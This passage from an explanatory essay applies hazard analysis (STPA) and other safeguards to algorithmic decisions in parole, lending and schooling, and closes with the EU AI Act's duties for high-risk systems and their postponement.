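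Feedback about mistakes is also lopsided, because the board finds out when someone it released commits a crime but not when someone it never saw would have stayed out of trouble. Leah Wang of the Prison Policy Initiative, a research group, told ProPublica that boards in many states have become more cautious partly because they fear public backlash. Louisiana can still see how people with moderate ratings behave after finishing their sentences, but by then they are older and the delay has already harmed them.

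In STPA, control can be unsafe in four ways: an action causes a hazard, a needed action is missing, an action comes at the wrong time, or an action lasts too long or stops too soon. The table gives examples, with a constraint for each.

| Unsafe control | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Staff rule a prisoner out because of a wrong entry in his record | H2 | Staff must show prisoners the facts behind a rating and correct errors before it takes effect |
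| Nobody reassesses a prisoner who completes treatment or becomes seriously ill | H2, H3 | Staff must recalculate the rating after such changes, with inputs that reflect them |
| A prisoner learns of his rating two months before his hearing | H2 | Staff must send out ratings at least a year before the eligibility date |
| A decades-old parole violation still rules a man out | H2, H3 | Old violations must count for less, unless data show that they still predict serious crimes |
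| The board releases a dangerous person because his rating is low | H1 | A low rating must never be enough for release |
| The department goes on using the instrument without publishing its errors | H4 | It must report each year how many people at each rating return to prison, and for what |

The analyst then asks how each unsafe action could happen. For the action in the first row, a clerk might enter another man's parole revocation in a prisoner's file. The software counts it and raises the prisoner's rating from low to moderate. He learns by letter that he is ineligible, and staff tell him, as they told Alexander, that nothing he does can change the score. The board cancels his hearing, although everyone except the clerk has followed the rules. ProPublica found similar mix-ups when it matched court records to people in Broward County, though a prison system should have better ways to identify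 people.

Some of these constraints could be adopted without a new law. The act does not name TIGER, so the corrections department could approve an instrument that counts treatment and recent conduct, if it proved accurate. But only the legislature could let the board hear cases with moderate ratings, which would be the most direct remedy for H2.

The analysis also reveals the combined effects of rules. Until recently, a nearly blind man in a wheelchair might have applied for medical parole if the department classed him as permanently disabled. Landry and the legislature have since abolished medical parole, ProPublica reported in 2026. Someone who studied only TIGER would miss that the state had removed another route to release for people whose ratings no longer fit them.

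### Four repairs for four kinds of failure

Möller and Hansson's four strategies suggest simpler repairs for other cases. For inherently safe design, Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend models that people can read and inputs that cause the outcome. They describe an IBM project to predict which employees would resign within six months. The team insisted on a model made of readable rules, and found that some rules reflected a pattern in the old data that would not last, because it came from contracts that tied staff to IBM for a fixed period after it bought their company.

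New York could have used a published points table, which would have let Glenn Rodríguez see at once how many points the wrong answer to question 19 had added. The prison could also have dropped the question, since the disciplinary record covered the same ground. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that adding an explanation to a complicated model afterward is a poor substitute for using a readable one, because the model does not use the explanation to decide. Readable models may be slightly less accurate on standard tests, and they can still be built to predict the wrong thing.

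Safety reserves suit lending, where models are less accurate for some groups. Take Varshney and Alemzadeh's 5/4 limit on the ratio of harm between groups, and count as harm the refusal of someone who would have repaid. If $w$ is the number of such refusals and $n$ the number of applicants, the limit is

$$\frac{w_p/n_p}{w_u/n_u} \le \frac{5}{4}$$

where $p$ stands for the protected group and $u$ for the other. If a lender wrongly refuses 132 of 1,000 protected applicants and 90 of 1,000 others, the ratio is 1.47 and the lender fails. It could pass by cutting the 132 to 112. But it could also pass by raising the 90 to 106, which would help nobody, so the limit needs a cap on total wrongful refusals alongside it.

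Chance also affects the measured ratio. With 1,000 applicants in each group, a measured ratio of 1.47 is compatible with a true ratio from about 1.14 to 1.89, so the lender may not be over the limit. With 10,000 in each group, the range narrows to between 1.35 and 1.59. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue that auditors should treat their work as continuous statistical monitoring of whether a system in use breaks a stated limit. A cautious lender would aim for a ratio well below 5/4. The lender also has to estimate which refused applicants would have repaid, perhaps from their other debts, as Blattner and Nelson did.

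Most systems with a reject option choose which cases to pass to a person by how close the score is to the threshold, which works badly for unusual people. Imagine a student lender whose model depends only on $r$, the applicant's debt divided by annual income:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = -4 + 1.5\,r$$

The lender's usual cutoff for refusal is a 20 percent predicted risk of default, but it sends cases between 10 and 30 percent to an underwriter. An applicant who owes 1.5 times her income has a predicted risk of 15 percent, so an underwriter reviews her case, although the lender has seen thousands like her. A trainee doctor who owes five times her income has a predicted risk of 97 percent, so the software refuses her without review.

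But if hardly anyone in the lender's records owed more than twice their income, the 97 percent is an extrapolation far beyond the data. The doctor's pay will probably rise steeply in a few years, and the model can't account for that. Varshney and Alemzadeh call distance from the threshold "fairly meaningless" where data is this sparse and recommend that a person always examine rare combinations of facts. At IBM, one such case was an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion and had no close match in the data. The lender could also have underwriters review any applicant with fewer than, say, 50 similar borrowers on file. They would need clear rules, since Earnest's underwriters treated some similar applicants differently.

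Procedural safeguards include audits, appeals and incident reports. Kenwood's school district could record every alert, who cancelled it, and how long it took all recipients to acknowledge the cancellation. Those records might reveal dangerous delays before another student is handcuffed. There is a precedent in medicine, where Alemzadeh and colleagues studied 14 years of incident reports sent to the US Food and Drug Administration to find out what goes wrong with surgical robots. Patients were harmed despite the robots' built-in protections, often because of a combination of a faulty instrument, the surgeon's actions and the patient's medical history.

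Vadlamani and colleagues note that when auditing a system, a company's own staff can usually inspect everything, while outside researchers can often only test inputs and outputs. The company's staff have more reason to overlook problems, so both kinds of audit are useful. Appeals add information that both may lack. An appeal is worth little unless people can see the facts used against them, the appeal comes before the harm is done, and the person deciding it has the power to change the result. The people who decided Idaho's Medicaid appeals lacked that power.

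### Evidence that hazard analysis works for AI

There is some evidence that people can use these methods on AI systems, but very little that using them reduces harm. In *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who work on machine learning in industry. They asked for first reactions to STPA and to an older method, failure mode and effects analysis, in which analysts examine how each part of a system could fail. The interviews suggested that both methods could bring structure to the patchy handling of social and ethical risks, but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry.

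In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and AJung Moon then tried STPA on three kinds of system, ranging from a simple linear regression to a generative model. The main steps carried over with a few changes. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), Simon Mylius applied the method to a published safety plan for an advanced AI system and concluded that it could identify causes of hazards that less structured analysis might miss.

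These studies show that STPA produces plausible lists of hazards. They did not measure whether fewer people were harmed, and the researchers who applied STPA were already interested in it. A better test would be to have several teams analyze the same system, some using STPA and some not, and compare their lists with the failures that later occurred.

### Costs, empty procedures and disputed losses

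Hazard analysis takes skilled people a lot of time, and so do the safeguards it recommends. In Louisiana it may still be worth the cost. Keeping someone in prison there costs $34,800 a year more than supervising them on parole. If reviewing a moderate rating cost $1,000, the reviews would pay for themselves as long as about one in 35 led to release a year earlier. This slightly overstates the savings, because a prison doesn't save the full average cost when one person leaves. A small lender with a simple scorecard has less to gain, and a short list of hazards may be enough.

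A company can also write a procedure and not follow it. Earnest's compliance officer, for example, never received the fair lending certificates its procedure called for. Companies can game tests too, as Volkswagen did in the diesel scandal that Vadlamani and colleagues cite. One sign of a genuine analysis is that somebody changed the system because of it.

Organisations turn most readily to human review as a safeguard, but it can be close to worthless. Dobbe cites a warning that calling for human oversight may lead to the "rubber stamping" of harmful systems, with front-line staff blamed for faults they can't control. A police supervisor approved the false match to Robert Williams in four minutes. Managers can measure how many errors reviewers catch by slipping cases with known errors into the queue. If reviewers catch a quarter of those errors, and the software is wrong in 5 percent of cases,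 review reduces the error rate only to about 3.75 percent.

STPA also can't determine which losses should count. A legislator who cares only about crimes by parolees would leave L2 off the list, and the rest of the analysis would then support a stricter rule. Auditors have the same difficulty. Vadlamani and colleagues describe a monitoring tool that confirmed ProPublica's claims about COMPAS under one definition of fairness and Northpointe's under another. Engineers can't settle this choice, but the analysis is still worth doing because, once the losses are written down, a prisoner's family or an opposing legislator can see what is missing and argue about it.

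### What the EU will require

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and imposes extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. High-risk uses include credit assessment and some uses in employment, education and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act doesn't apply to Louisiana's parole system, but a similar tool in Europe would probably fall under law enforcement.

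A company that supplies a credit scoring system will have to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, including those from foreseeable misuse
- check its data for biases and correct them
- keep technical documentation and automatic logs
- give users clear instructions and design the system so that people can oversee it
- make it suitably accurate, robust and secure
- monitor it in use and report serious incidents

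A bank must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, and must assign competent people to oversee it. Applicants can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them.

The Act requires risk management but not STPA, so a supplier could comply with either a thorough analysis or long documentation that nobody reads. Of the high-risk uses the Act lists separately from regulated products, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors, so suppliers of credit-scoring systems will check their own compliance.

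These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. It came into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. Its stated reasons are that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise them, and that keeping the old date would have raised costs more than the legislators thought justified. The argument is reasonable, because rules without standards or supervisors encourage the empty paperwork that critics fear, but the delay means borrowers will wait another 16 months for the protections.

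Suppliers and users of AI systems may now process sensitive data, such as a person's ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. European lenders can therefore use data on ethnic origin in some checks for which American lenders have to guess it from names and addresses.

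A credit score that a private bank puts into service before 2 December 2027 is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly, and suppliers may keep selling the same model. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Lenders refit their scores from time to time, so how long older scores stay exempt will depend largely on what regulators count as a significant change.
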